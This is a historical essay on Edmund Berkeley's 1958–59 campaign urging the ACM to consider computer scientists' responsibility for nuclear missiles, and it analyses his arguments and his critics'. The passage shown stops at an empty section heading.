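# Edmund Berkeley's campaign for the ACM to take up nuclear war and social responsibility

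## Berkeley, the ACM and the computers behind nuclear missiles

Edmund Callis Berkeley (1909–1988) was an American actuary, writer and publisher who helped found the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the first professional society for computing, in 1947. In 1958 he began pressing the ACM to consider whether people who work with computers are responsible for how others use the machines. His main concern was nuclear missiles. The ACM appointed a committee that included Berkeley, and in 1959 it accepted the committee's report without taking a position of its own.

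### Berkeley's career to 1958

Berkeley took a degree in mathematics at Harvard in 1930 and hoped to become a creative mathematician. According to Longo (2013), in *On the Procrustean Bed*, his parents wanted something safer for him, so he went into life insurance, first at Mutual Life in New York and from 1934 at the Prudential in Newark. He joined the Navy in 1942. His service included time in the ballistics section of the Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren, which gave him some experience of military calculation before he came to object to it. The Navy did not assign him to Howard Aiken's laboratory at Harvard, home of the Mark I, a very large automatic calculator, until August 1945. He left the following April, according to *Edmund Berkeley and the Origins of ACM* in Communications of the ACM.

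Those eight months set the direction of his career. Back at the Prudential, he spent about two thirds of his time working out how an insurer could use machines that hardly existed yet. Yates (1993), in *From Tabulators to Early Computers in the U.S. Life Insurance Industry*, reports that Berkeley made sixty visits on the subject in the last five months of 1946. In August 1947 the company signed a $20,000 contract with J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had built the wartime computer ENIAC and were designing what became the Univac.

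He resigned in July 1948 to work for himself. The next year he published *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, which the IEEE Computer Society's *Edmund C. Berkeley* describes as the first popularization of computers. In 1951 he started Computers and Automation, a trade magazine that he owned and edited. He also wrote for it under the name Neil Macdonald, and the masthead listed "Neil D. Macdonald" as assistant editor. He sold kits for small logic machines too. Most of this work was meant to do more than earn him a living. According to SNAC's *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, an entry in an online directory of archives, he believed that the nuclear threat would end if ordinary people learned to think logically.

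Accounts differ on why Berkeley left the Prudential. According to the biography on SNAC, taken from the guide to his papers at the Charles Babbage Institute, he worked on a company project to identify the greatest modern hazards and concluded that nuclear war was the greatest. The Prudential dropped the project and forbade him to continue it even in his own time, because it feared for its reputation, and he resigned because he thought it his duty to work against nuclear war. The Computer History Museum's *Edmund C. Berkeley papers* gives the same account in very similar words, so the two are probably not independent. A shorter summary of his papers, also on SNAC, includes the hazards project but omits the ban.

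Longo emphasizes a different reason for Berkeley's departure. She quotes his own explanation, from 1955, that a change of vice presidents had led to deep cuts in his computer assignment. The history in Communications of the ACM, which draws on his letters and memos, supports this. The new vice president, F. B. Gerhard, had less sympathy for the work, and delays in the Eckert and Mauchly contract had hurt Berkeley's standing. Berkeley had in any case been sketching plans for a consulting firm since December 1946. Yates also describes his departure without mentioning nuclear war.

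The documents from the time therefore favor the computing explanation, though they do not rule out the ban. Berkeley did not mention a ban in his 1955 account, but that is weak evidence against one. He wrote the account for his Harvard class's anniversary report and admitted in the same entry, "I don't speak out as freely as I used to," which he blamed on Senator Joseph McCarthy and others who promoted guilt by association. If the company did impose a ban, it probably gave him a further reason to take a step he had been considering for eighteen months.

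He occasionally spoke out in those years. In a 1952 magazine article he described himself as one of the people "who do not wish to be contaminated with classified information". The 1955 entry also stated that the Russians would never start a shooting war and that the struggle of the century was one of ideas. By 1958 he was campaigning openly, and that year he became active in the Committee for a SANE Nuclear Policy, a peace group led by the editor Norman Cousins. He published its newsletter for Greater Boston and, according to Longo, was on its national board by 1959.

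### The ACM and its members' employers

The ACM grew partly out of a complaint about military secrecy. At the close of a symposium at Harvard in January 1947, Samuel Caldwell of MIT appealed for the free exchange of information about computing. According to Communications of the ACM, he was unhappy with the secrecy around military-funded computers. That June, Berkeley quoted the appeal in a notice proposing an "Eastern Association for Computing Machinery", and by August he had letters of interest from 175 people in 64 organizations. Samuel Williams, the lead engineer of Bell Laboratories' relay computers, protested that someone so junior had taken the initiative, and doubted that computing needed its own society.

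The association first met at Columbia University on September 15, 1947. It elected John Curtiss, director of the National Applied Mathematics Laboratories, as president, and Berkeley volunteered to be secretary, an office he held until 1953. By January 1948 it had 350 members, spread widely enough that the founders dropped "Eastern" from the name.

The constitution that Berkeley helped to draft made the Council the ACM's governing body. The membership elected the president and vice president, and the Council chose the secretary and treasurer. The Council also included members-at-large to represent the various professional groups with an interest in computers, who were mathematicians, engineers, manufacturers and government officials. When Berkeley wanted the ACM to take up social responsibility in 1958, he had to persuade the Council, and he had been out of office for five years.

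Berkeley also had to reckon with where the members worked. The ACM held its first official national meeting in December 1947 at the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories in Aberdeen, Maryland. In September 1958 Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania, who chaired the new committee, warned his colleagues in a letter quoted by Longo that "a large portion of the ACM membership is involved with government work". Gorn gave no figure, and government work includes more than weapons work.

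SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the Air Force's computerized air defense system, and its workforce gives some idea of the scale of military computing. According to MITRE, a division of the RAND Corporation broke away in November 1956 to form the System Development Corporation, with a $20 million contract to continue RAND's work and further contracts to program the SAGE computers. MITRE was formed in July 1958 to continue the system's engineering, and 486 employees of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory moved there, including Robert Everett, MITRE's first technical director. Ten years earlier, the entire ACM had 350 members.

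Berkeley's magazine sold advertising to these employers. The March issue of Computers and Automation (1958) ran a notice from the Burroughs Corporation's military field service division seeking data processing engineers, and another from the System Development Corporation inviting programmers to work on "the largest man-computer system in the nation". The editorial pages of the same issue described Digitair, a 120-pound computer from Hughes Aircraft that could fly an interceptor through supersonic combat and leave the pilot free for tactical decisions.

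### Why missiles needed computers

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and in November it launched a second. Americans took the satellites as a military warning, because a rocket that can put a heavy object into orbit can also serve as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), carrying a warhead to another continent.

An ICBM needs a computer to hit its target. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, and then the warhead coasts along a curve like a thrown stone. Where it lands therefore depends on its speed and direction when the engines stop, and a small error in either can make it miss by miles. During the burn, a computer on board or on the ground has to compare the missile's measured motion with the motion needed to reach the target, correct the steering, and cut the engines at the right instant.

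Defense also needed computers, most notably for SAGE. The project originated in September 1949, when an American aircraft returned to Alaska with air samples collected east of Kamchatka. The samples were so radioactive that only an atomic explosion could account for them, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The Soviet Union now had the bomb, and the United States wanted warning of the aircraft that might deliver it. SAGE eventually linked 23 sites in the United States and Canada, processed radar and weather reports in real time and coordinated the weapons that would meet an attack, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*. Each installation had two computers, so that one could take over from the other. The first direction center became operational in 1958 at McGuire Air Force Base, according to the museum's *SAGE building at McGuire Air Force Base*.

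But SAGE was a defense against bombers, and by the time the whole system was working, in 1963, missiles had become the main threat. A missile would arrive in less than half an hour, and in 1958 nobody had a way to shoot one down. The only response left was to retaliate, and the short time available raised the question of how much of that decision people could make themselves.

### Pickering's warning and Burke's stand-off

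W. H. Pickering, a rocketry specialist who headed the Jet Propulsion Laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, raised that question publicly in the *New York Herald Tribune* on January 22, 1958, under the headline "Machine's Mistake May Doom World". *Computers and Automation* reprinted his warning in March.

Pickering began by writing that one push button now equaled one city, and that the man at the button would be a soldier on guard at an isolated launching site, not the ruler of a country. Military strategists had concluded that the only answer was the threat of immediate and total retaliation. In practice, that meant detecting the enemy's missiles in flight and launching one's own before they landed, since the launching sites might not survive. Even a successful anti-missile missile would not change this basic strategy.

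The next step in the argument was that launching within minutes would require long-range radar, a communication network to alert the targets and order the launch, and elaborate computers to tell whether a radar signal came from an enemy missile, a friendly airplane or a meteor. An observer who stopped to check the calculations would be too late. So the decision to destroy an enemy nation, and by inference one's own, would be made "by a radar set, a telephone circuit, an electronic computer".

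Pickering concluded that, because equipment fails, a failure was "almost inevitable" if international tension lasted for any length of time, and that mutual destruction would follow. Neither side could protect itself by building better machines, because American lives would also depend on a computer in the Soviet Union. He accepted that perhaps no government would knowingly start a war that destroyed its own country, but said that in a few years governments would no longer make that choice. He had no remedy to offer in the political climate of the time.

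The argument is strong if its premises hold, but two of them are open to doubt. The first is that no person would check an alarm before missiles were launched. Pickering was predicting this, not describing a system in service, and SAGE, for example, had technicians at consoles. The second is that a failure would lead to war. Many failures would leave a radar blind or a missile on the ground, and only a particular kind would produce a convincing false signal of an attack. If the chance of such an error in any year is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks toward zero as the years pass, provided that *p* does not fall. The chance of disaster reaches 50% after about seventy years if *p* is 1%, and after about seven years if *p* is 10%. Pickering gave no estimate of *p*, and "almost inevitable" within a single period of tension requires a high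 one. Duplicate computers like SAGE's would lower *p*, but they help little when both machines work perfectly and mistake the same meteor for a missile.

Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, spoke to a Senate subcommittee on preparedness in the same month, and Berkeley printed excerpts from the *New York Times* report of January 30 beside Pickering's article. Burke expected that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy each other and that no amount of money could prevent it. The censor deleted his estimate of the date. He expected the stand-off to last for generations, with the possibility, "which we have got to learn to live with", that some madman would press the button and wipe out the Northern Hemisphere. He thought a deliberate war unlikely because the Soviet leaders were calculating and Khrushchev would be prudent. He expected small wars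 and psychological penetration instead.

Burke and Pickering agreed about the weapons but disagreed about what kept them from being used. Burke relied on the prudence of leaders and treated a madman as a residual risk. Pickering thought prudence would soon be irrelevant, because a few faulty tubes could start a war even if everyone were sane. Burke's forecast is also less reassuring than he made it sound, because a small yearly chance of a madman accumulates over generations, just as a small chance of a faulty circuit does. Berkeley may have found Pickering's danger more persuasive. He had been sure in 1955 that the Russians would not start a war, but an accident could start one without their choosing to.

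Berkeley ran both statements as the last item in a feature on novel applications of computers, right after a piece on a machine that played bridge, and titled them "Destruction of Civilized Existence by Automatic Computing Controls". In the comment that followed, he wrote that the Romans of Pompeii had lived comfortably under a volcano they thought extinct until it erupted in A.D. 79. He then gave readers much the same choice about each man's estimate: accept it and carry on, show that it was wrong, or do something about it. In Burke's case, doing something meant negotiating urgently to make sure that "this application of computers" could never happen. The "we" of that editorial could have meant any American, but elsewhere in the magazine that year, most pointedly in a parable about a locksmith, he argued that it meant computer people in particular.

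## Berkeley's argument that computer scientists answer for the weapons they help build

Berkeley built his case over the first five months of 1958, beginning with an exchange in the January issue of Computers and Automation. Mrs. P. Cammer of Huntington, New York, had written to say that she cared about computers only so far as they improved human life. She thought it an outrage that great minds worked on bombs and "idiot missiles", and she enclosed a clipping about a plan to move $600 million from farm programs to missiles. Berkeley headed the exchange "Curse or Blessing?" He asked whether computers were a curse or a blessing, whether missiles were, and what responsibility scientists bear for the developments they produce.

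In January he argued only that magazines should discuss these questions, and did not answer them himself. Hundreds of American magazines, he wrote, either agreed with the government on everything but details or avoided controversy. He named The New Yorker, the Saturday Review and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as exceptions, and asked readers to vote on whether his own magazine should follow their example. In February he published an editorial, "Cooperation in Horror", which according to Longo called for a general discussion of the "social responsibilities of computer scientists and engineers".

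In the April 1958 issue of Computers and Automation, Berkeley argued that the subject belonged to computer scientists in particular because a ballistic missile would be worthless without good automatic programming inside it and good automatic navigation. If someone could wipe out the computer art at that moment, he wrote, the threat of ICBMs with nuclear warheads would vanish, because nobody could direct them to a target. He was right about missiles, although bombers could still have delivered nuclear weapons.

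Berkeley then listed what a computer scientist could do. The scientist could think about which applications were right or wrong, though this would take time away from designing circuits. He could discuss the subject with others, even though companies expected a good "organization man" to accept the team's standards without question. Berkeley replied that it was not right for a man "to delegate his conscience to anyone else". The scientist could also write to Congressmen, organize with other people, or refuse to do what he thought wrong and accept the consequences, "harsh though they may be". Refusal was the only step for which he might lose his job, and Berkeley asked it only of someone who had already judged the work wrong. His one example of such work was computing how to spread poison gas effectively.

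### The locksmith

Berkeley made the full argument in an eight-page article, signed Neil Macdonald, in the May 1958 issue of Computers and Automation. (Longo's notes date it to January.) He wrote it as replies to three readers. Two doubted that the magazine should discuss the subject often, or that computer scientists had any expertise in it. The third, Herbert B. Keller of New York, denied the main claim, writing that computer scientists had no special responsibilities, "just the responsibilities of all scientists and citizens".

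Berkeley first pointed out that computer scientists had already accepted some professional duties. They compared machines on their merits and did not distort the comparison to suit a political party, the way the Soviet geneticist Lysenko had distorted his theory of heredity under Stalin. They were loyal to their employers, colleagues, profession and customers, and the employer or customer was often the military. Berkeley asked whether they also owed loyalty to their country "as distinct from the government", and to mankind, and he answered with a parable.

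A stranger asks a skillful locksmith to make a key for a safe but will not say whose it is. He offers good pay, all the tools the locksmith wants, fascinating scientific problems, and permission to publish any papers that do not reveal too much. The locksmith must go blindfolded. He has doubts, but a living is hard to earn, and he tells himself that the stranger "would just get another locksmith". After several years he opens the safe. The stranger pays him, warns him to keep quiet and sends him home. A few weeks later the locksmith reads in the newspaper that the safe held a guidance mechanism for flying weapons, some as small as a wasp. With it the stranger can kill any person or destroy any city, and he now gives orders to the whole world.

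The offer closely resembles classified research, including the publishable papers. According to Berkeley, the law already required a locksmith to satisfy himself that a customer had a right to have a safe opened, and the more valuable the contents, the more carefully he had to check. For an ICBM with a hydrogen warhead, Berkeley compared the locksmith to the atomic scientists who made the warhead, the men who made the rocket motors, and the computer scientists who made the guidance system. He concluded that a computer scientist "does not have the right to shut his eyes". The computer scientist has a special responsibility, in Berkeley's view, because nobody can open the safe without him.

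Keller could have accepted much of this. The duty could still be one that everyone has, since anyone whom a stranger asks to open a safe should find out whose it is, and a locksmith just gets asked more often. But there is also a practical difference, because a man can vote and write to his Congressman as a citizen and still go on making keys. Norman Polster of Southampton, Pennsylvania, had addressed this in a letter to the April issue, where he wrote that it was not sufficient to stay in a job one felt to be morally wrong while working as a citizen to change the result.

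Berkeley also concluded more than his argument supports. He assigned a special responsibility to all computer scientists, but the parable covers only those who work on guidance or something like it. The same issue described ERMA, a machine that handled checking accounts for the Bank of America, and the stranger in the parable did not need its designers. Earlier in the article, Berkeley did give them a different duty, to take the initiative in finding socially useful applications. He suggested using computers to study the recession at the time, when more than five million Americans were out of work. One of his precedents was the atomic scientists who had persuaded President Roosevelt to start the Manhattan Project, an odd choice for his purposes because their initiative led to the bomb.

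### Would another locksmith have taken the job?

Berkeley's story includes the locksmith's excuse but doesn't answer it. The excuse is serious because a project can need a group of people without needing any particular member. If a guidance project needs 50 mathematicians and 500 are able and willing to do the work, one refusal has no effect. The project falls short only if at least 451 refuse.

The April editorial contains the beginnings of two answers. One is to organize, since 451 people acting together can do what one cannot. This may be part of why Berkeley wanted a professional society to take up the subject. The other is that a person should refuse to do wrong whatever the effect of refusing. A getaway driver is not excused because the gang could have found another driver. But this answer assumes that the work is wrong, so it cannot show that missile work is wrong.

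Replacements were also harder to find than the locksmith assumed. Space Technology Laboratories advertised for mathematicians, engineers and physicists to work on the Air Force's ballistic missile program on the same page where Berkeley began discussing the stranger's guilt. Two pages earlier, Republic Aviation advertised for applied mathematicians with at least three years' programming experience. If a few experienced people had refused, they might have delayed a project, though they probably wouldn't have stopped it.

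A version of the excuse came up again in October, when the ACM committee discussed whether people would make weapons with or without computers. According to Longo, Berkeley replied that a question was "trivial" if people could solve it with or without a computer, and he moved on to machines that would choose what people read. This was a weak reply. He could have argued that the ICBM was not a trivial case if nobody could aim one without a computer.

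A more serious weakness is that the parable has only one stranger, whereas the arms race had two rival powers. Berkeley imagined the computer art wiped out everywhere at once, but a refusal by American computer people would have removed it only from the United States. Soviet engineers had much less freedom to refuse and would presumably have carried on. One power might then have been able to threaten everyone else, much as at the end of the parable. American bombers could still have retaliated, so the result need not have been so stark, but anyone arguing for organized refusal has to deal with the problem, and Berkeley did not.

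These difficulties count against a duty to refuse, but much less against the duty Berkeley asserted in May, which was to examine the stranger. A locksmith can be at fault for not asking whose safe it is, even if refusing the job would have changed nothing.

### The Nuremberg judgment and the four tests

Berkeley thought the trial of the Nazi leaders at Nuremberg showed conclusively that the stranger was a criminal. He quoted at length from *Tyranny on Trial*, a 1954 book by Whitney R. Harris, who had served on the American prosecution staff. The tribunal held that starting a war of aggression was "the supreme international crime". Harris added that an aggressive war does not become defensive because someone calls it that, and that nobody could claim absolute immunity for obeying orders.

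This settles the question for the parable, where the stranger announces that he will destroy anyone who disobeys him, but not for either government in 1958. The tribunal was judging men who had launched a war, whereas a deterrent is meant to prevent one by threatening retaliation. A government can call a weapon a deterrent and intend something else, and Harris's remark about defensive war applies to that too. But Harris also admitted that the concept of aggression was difficult to apply in close cases, and building a missile that nobody has fired is at best one of them.

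The Nuremberg defendants were also leaders, so they resemble the stranger more than the locksmith. Later American tribunals in the same city tried the heads of Krupp and I.G. Farben, which had armed and supplied Germany. The tribunals acquitted them of the charges of aggressive war, although they convicted many of them of plunder or of using slave labor. If the charge failed against the men who ran the factories, it would be hard to sustain against a programmer. Berkeley could still say that the programmer had done something morally wrong, but he claimed a "moral and legal duty", and the legal part has little support.

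Longo reads him as concluding that organizations acted criminally when they asked computer developers to create lethal weapons, and that individuals who carried out the orders did too. Berkeley's text seems more cautious than this. He made the guilt depend on what the customer was really preparing for, and he proposed a way to find out. The stranger would not state his purpose and might not understand it himself, so the locksmith had to look at his deeds. For an arms race between two countries, A and B, Berkeley suggested four tests:

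- whether either country has armed bases surrounding the other;
- whether each is increasing or decreasing its military forces, and expanding or contracting its nuclear testing;
- what political or territorial changes each demands that it could probably get only by force;
- whether each country's economy could remain stable without heavy war preparations.

An engineer could have applied the first two tests largely from newspapers. In May 1958 the United States had bases around the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union had nothing comparable around the United States. The Soviet government had announced at the end of March that it was suspending nuclear tests, while the Americans were in the middle of a series in the Pacific. On these points the United States looked like the more threatening country. Many Americans would have replied that allies had accepted the bases because they feared a Soviet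 attack, and that the Soviet Union could easily pause because it had just finished its own series. Those replies are reasonable, but an engineer applying the tests would have had no way to take them into account.

The other two tests are harder to apply. Deciding whether a country could get what it wants only by force requires a political forecast, and economists disagree about whether an economy could do without arms spending. Berkeley gave no rule for weighing one test against another and did not explain what an engineer should do if both countries failed. He called the four tests the start of a long list, and he never said what A and B stood for. An engineer who worked through the tests would know more about his customer than the blindfolded locksmith did, but he probably would not reach the objective answer Berkeley expected.

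### The argument of the beard

The last part of the article concerns the "argument of the beard", a fallacy that Berkeley found in *Applied Logic*, a textbook by W. W. Little, W. H. Wilson and W. E. Moore. One whisker does not make a beard, and 350 perhaps do, but nobody can name the exact number at which a beard begins. The fallacy is to conclude from this that there is no real difference between having a beard and not having one. The book's other example is a car that can carry seven people in an emergency. Someone might argue that it can therefore carry one more, and then one more after that.

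Berkeley used the term for a failure to notice that small steps have added up to a huge change. He thought the British and French governments had made this mistake in 1938, when they let Hitler take the Sudetenland. He admitted to making it too. Even as he wrote, he half believed he would wake up and find that the nuclear danger had been a bad dream.

He then imagined four computer scientists. The first works on an early warning radar network and reasons that he is helping to defend his country. The second works on guidance for an air-to-air missile that can knock down whatever the radar detects, and he says he is doing no worse than the first. The third works on guidance for an ICBM and reasons that his country will launch it only if an enemy ICBM is coming. The fourth calculates how poison gases spread and is very sure that his country will use gas only if the enemy does.

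In Berkeley's scenario, somebody then believes a false report of a gas attack or mistakes a meteor for a missile, or a badly maintained computer fails in a distant country, the failure Pickering feared. ICBMs land on New York, Chicago, Moscow and Leningrad and kill at least 20 million people. Berkeley believed this would exceed all the deaths of World War II. He was wrong, since most estimates are above 50 million, but his argument does not depend on the comparison.

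The argument depends on the word "only". The men working on the ICBM and the gas excuse themselves by saying that their side will use the weapon only if the enemy attacks first. But a false alarm makes the people in command believe that the enemy has attacked, and they would then use a weapon meant for retaliation just as an aggressor would. This is the best argument in the article because it does not require a criminal stranger and applies even to a country that passes all four tests. It shares the weaknesses of Pickering's forecast, particularly the assumption that nobody would catch the error in time.

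The argument of the beard adds less to Berkeley's case. Only the man with the air-to-air missile reasons in the way the textbook warns against, by comparing himself with a neighbor whose work is slightly more innocent. The others claim that defense is different from attack, and according to the textbook, a difference can be real even when nobody can draw a sharp line. One could make the same charge against Berkeley, because he showed that radar shades into missiles and missiles into poison gas, and then treated the radar man and the gas man much alike.

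The man who works on radar also has a good reply. If false alarms are the danger, somebody should build a radar network that rarely produces them. If everyone with scruples leaves, the project will continue, and the people who remain may build a worse network.

### Sutro's and Johnson's objections

Louis Sutro of Needham, Massachusetts, took a similar view in a letter in the same issue. He thanked Berkeley for publishing Pickering and Burke but did not think that their facts led to their conclusions. Automatic controls, he wrote, "instead of precipitating a nuclear war, may help prevent it". He called it unintelligent for man to combine nuclear weapons with unreliable controls, but thought that perhaps man could not help it without assistance. He cited the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby, who thought that human intelligence had stopped evolving for the time being and that computers could amplify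 it. Sutro suggested that computers might help men in key government positions to act more intelligently. They might also allow a worldwide system to watch for war preparations and shoot down missiles from any source, or at least provide some redundancy in the controls of both sides' ICBMs.

Sutro accepted that computer people had a responsibility, but he disagreed about what a responsible person would do. His answer fits with Berkeley's own wish that they look for socially useful applications. But he admitted that he was guessing, and his proposals need a good deal of cooperation between enemies. A worldwide defense would require both sides to trust whoever ran it. Redundancy is more practical, since each side can add it alone and has a selfish reason to want the other's controls to be reliable. Neither proposal gives officials more time to think once an alarm has sounded, which was the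 center of Pickering's argument. Berkeley printed the letter without a reply.

Charles H. Johnson, who edited the Journal of Machine Accounting, reprinted about fifteen of the article's seventy-odd paragraphs in December 1958, with a rebuttal. Berkeley published the quarrel in Computers and Automation in May 1959. As Macdonald quoted him there, Johnson called it presumptuous to assume that a computer scientist could "regulate the behavior of the rest of the world". He said computer scientists should be given responsibility for world behavior only if they could guarantee justice and peace to all nations, and that they "should not be deluded by such theories".

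Macdonald answered that he had made no such assumption, and he was right, because his claim that a missile needs computer scientists does not imply that peace needs nothing else. He also complained that Johnson had printed some of the paragraphs out of order and demanded that he reprint the whole article. Johnson refused for lack of space and suggested that interested readers buy the magazine it came from. He did print a correction to the spelling of Macdonald's name, which Macdonald compared to a slap in the face. Macdonald accused him of acting as prosecutor and judge at once, and the editor of Computers and Automation closed the exchange by promising that the magazine would always publish disagreement. Berkeley was that editor and had also written as Macdonald, so readers who did not know about the pseudonym took the aggrieved contributor and the fair-minded editor for two different people.

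Johnson's objection still has some merit. Berkeley wanted computer scientists to judge whether a country was preparing for aggression, and in April he had encouraged them to refuse work and to organize. If enough of them had done both, a few thousand specialists could have overruled an elected government on a question of defense. Berkeley might have replied that declining a job is not governing. That reply is convincing for one person acting on conscience, but less so for an organized profession that knows its employer cannot do without it.

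Johnson had also shown the article to his advisory board and to two engineers. They said, in essence, that it left readers to work out Macdonald's opinion for themselves. Macdonald replied that he had clearly stated two conclusions: that computer scientists had the responsibility of the locksmith, and that a committee of them should study the subject, which the ACM's committee had since done. Both are in the article, but nothing in it, including the discussion of Nuremberg, makes clear whether Berkeley thought a man working on ICBM guidance should resign.

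## The case for keeping the ACM to technical work

Many of the objections to Berkeley's campaign concerned the ACM's role more than missiles. A person could accept everything in the locksmith parable and still want the ACM to keep to circuits and programs, just as a pacifist can belong to a chess club without wanting it to pass resolutions on disarmament. Readers of Computers and Automation raised such objections in the spring of 1958. Berkeley met similar ones from the ACM's committee that autumn, and from a member of the Council.

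### Two readers' doubts

Edward Jordan of Poughkeepsie, New York, thought an occasional article on social responsibility worthwhile, but complained that people usually treated such subjects with "too much emotion and sentiment" and too little logic and common sense. Berkeley put the last phrase in the title of his May article, but he rejected "occasional". He wrote in Computers and Automation that every subject has a natural frequency of discussion, which depends on how urgently its problems need solving. Until about 1952, he argued, computer people had mostly needed to make the machines fast and reliable, find a satisfactory memory and persuade businesses to buy. Since then the main problems had been about applications, and the government was one of the biggest users. The Census Bureau had bought the first giant electronic computer, and the Atomic Energy Commission could hardly do its research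 without such machines. Berkeley concluded that it was logical to discuss social responsibility often.

Berkeley showed in his reply that applications had become important, but Jordan had not denied this. A magazine can print a technical article every month on an application, such as how the Census Bureau tabulates a population, without asking whether the work is right. Berkeley also had to show that the people who build an application should judge it, which was the point in dispute.

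Carl Berkley, a reader in Great Notch, New Jersey, wrote that computer scientists were "just as unqualified as other people in the social sciences". In a long reply, Edmund Berkeley wrote that questioning a critic's competence is a favorite technique of people whose own arguments are a little weak. He described computer science as mathematics and logic, plus machines to do much of the labor. He argued that mathematics applies to anything, since the same numbers can count marbles in a bag or planets in the solar system, so a mathematician could usually do good work on a new problem after studying its conditions for a few days. A mathematician with data on the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries could "discuss with authority" how much likelier nuclear war had become. Berkeley admitted that some social questions were hard, such as finding the best conditions for teaching children to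 read, because children vary so much and change while people are observing them. But he thought the nuclear questions were simple ones about probability.

Berkeley was probably too confident about this. Three countries had nuclear weapons in 1958, which makes three pairs that could fight each other. Since *n* countries make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, two more nuclear powers would raise the number to ten. If every pair were equally dangerous, the risk would roughly triple. But one of the original pairs was the United States and Britain, and a mathematician cannot calculate how much less likely they were to fight each other than the United States and the Soviet Union were. Any estimate of the risk depends almost entirely on political judgments like this one. Berkeley's years in insurance may have misled him. An actuary can predict deaths because he has records of many thousands of similar lives,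 but nobody had records of nuclear wars.

Carl Berkley's remark proves less than it seems to, however. It puts computer scientists on the same footing as other people, who don't need training in social science to vote. The remark does count against presenting computer scientists' opinions as expert ones. That matters more for a learned society than for someone writing to an editor, because outsiders may assume that a society speaks from expertise.

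Berkeley also conceded that the social responsibility of mathematicians does not belong in the study of mathematics, though he added that mathematicians should still care about the effects of their work. His opponents in the ACM could have used this concession to argue that the social responsibility of computer people is not part of computer science. A society for computer science could then leave the subject to its members' consciences or to some other organization.

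### Gorn's scientific society

Saul Gorn, the committee's chairman, took nearly this position. In a letter of September 17, 1958, which Longo quotes, he said his personal reaction was that the ACM "has a purely scientific function". He thought scientists should discover what computers could do, regardless of whether other people would use the results for good or ill.

In the same letter, he warned about government work and predicted that members would disagree about whether an application that was undesirable in a private company was also undesirable when the government used it. He also expected questions of patriotism to arise. Such disagreement is a reason for the ACM to stay silent even if one rejects Gorn's principle. If the ACM condemned missile guidance, a member who worked on it would have to resign or keep paying dues to a body that called his work wrong. The ACM might lose many members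 this way and have no effect on the missiles.

Gorn's principle depends on separating discovery from use. That is reasonable for a faster sorting method or a better computer memory, whose inventor cannot know who will use it, but not for a guidance system, whose use the customer has decided before the work begins. An engineer who fits a computer into a particular missile is not exploring the scope of computer applications. Gorn could have replied that this engineer acts for his employer, while the ACM only publishes general results. That would be a fair defense of the society, but it would not answer Berkeley's argument about the engineer's own responsibility.

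Berkeley answered Gorn's letter five days later. In the passages that Longo quotes, he repeated his point about missiles, calling their dependence on computer scientists a "stubborn fact which affects us", but did not argue about the ACM's function. He also added patriotism and internationalism as a sixth topic to Gorn's five questions, defining patriotism as loyalty to one country and internationalism as loyalty to the United Nations. Gorn had mentioned patriotism as a source of trouble, and Berkeley wanted the committee to discuss it openly.

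### A national or an international society

In the same letter Berkeley argued that the committee should consider all of the ACM's members, who lived in the United States, Canada, England and elsewhere. Arvid Jacobson, a committee member from the mathematics department at Wayne State University, disagreed with him about this but accepted more of his case than Gorn did. Jacobson thought that the ACM should discuss how people applied computers, as long as it relied on persuasion and education and did not try to dictate. He also thought that computer people had a particular duty to be aware of the consequences of their behavior, which is close to the special responsibility that Keller had denied. He wrote that they were the "components" that most sensitively influenced the response of the whole system, meaning society.

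Jacobson differed from Berkeley about whom computer people should serve. He wrote on September 30 that, in a world of national rivalries, members had to think of the ACM as "an agency belonging to our nation". He argued that a person could speak of loyalty to the United Nations only after accepting loyalty to his community and country. After the committee met in October, Jacobson added that the ACM had to be a national organization before it could be an international one, because computing was so closely tied to the country's defense. He advised leaving the question of loyalties out of any resolution because it was controversial.

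Berkeley had the better argument about whether the ACM was an American institution. It could hardly belong to one nation when its Council included Maurice Wilkes, the British scientist who had led the building of the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, England. But an international membership does not by itself support Berkeley's campaign. If members owe loyalty to different governments, a society that judges weapons must either favor one government's weapons or condemn them all. The members' most obvious shared interest is computing, so the facts Berkeley cited support Gorn's position at least as well as his own.

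According to Computers and Automation, which misprinted his name as "M. S. Wilkes", Wilkes wrote to the Council some months before May 1959. He warned that authorities in some foreign countries might change their attitude to the ACM's publications if these included material on social responsibility, and he gave postal classification as an example. Presumably he meant that officials might stop treating a journal as scientific if they decided it was political.

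This objection concerned only what the ACM printed, and it would stand even if Berkeley was right about everything else. Losing the scientific classification would also have harmed members overseas, whose interests Berkeley wanted the committee to consider. The magazine called the possibility "remote and farfetched" at a time when, it said, freedom to discuss was returning all over the world. That general impression is weak evidence of what a postal official in a particular country would do. Berkeley could have offered better evidence from his own business, since he sold subscriptions abroad and had been printing such material for more than a year. But his experience might not have applied to the ACM, because a trade magazine may not have had a scientific classification to lose.

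### Telling good applications from bad

A society willing to discuss applications would still need a way to tell good ones from bad. Jacobson regarded the computer as a social good in a broad sense, because almost every area of research depended on it. Berkeley wanted to judge applications one at a time, and on September 22 he sent the committee a draft definition of a socially desirable application. It had to let people do more useful work with less effort, advance knowledge, or increase human happiness generally. It also could not lead to widespread death, destruction, unemployment, poverty, famine or disease, or to any loss of democratic freedoms.

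The definition works for easy cases. An IBM 704 computer that went to Tokyo to track typhoons would pass, and Berkeley's example of calculations for spreading poison gas would fail. The definition is much less useful for judging missiles. Someone who believed in deterrence would say that an ICBM prevents widespread death by preventing a war, while Berkeley thought that it would sooner or later cause one. Both could accept the definition and still disagree about the missile's effects.

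The condition about unemployment may also have excluded more than Berkeley intended. A machine that does clerks' work lets people do more with less effort, but it may also put the clerks out of work. Berkeley had spent his last years at the Prudential planning for such machines. Replacing one insurer's clerks would not cause widespread unemployment, but replacing the clerks in every large office in the country might. Each sale could then look harmless even though the sales together were not, which is the kind of accumulation he had warned about in the argument of the beard.

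The committee could still have agreed that some applications were bad, but a list that most members would accept would probably have been short and might well have left out missiles.

### The readers' ballot

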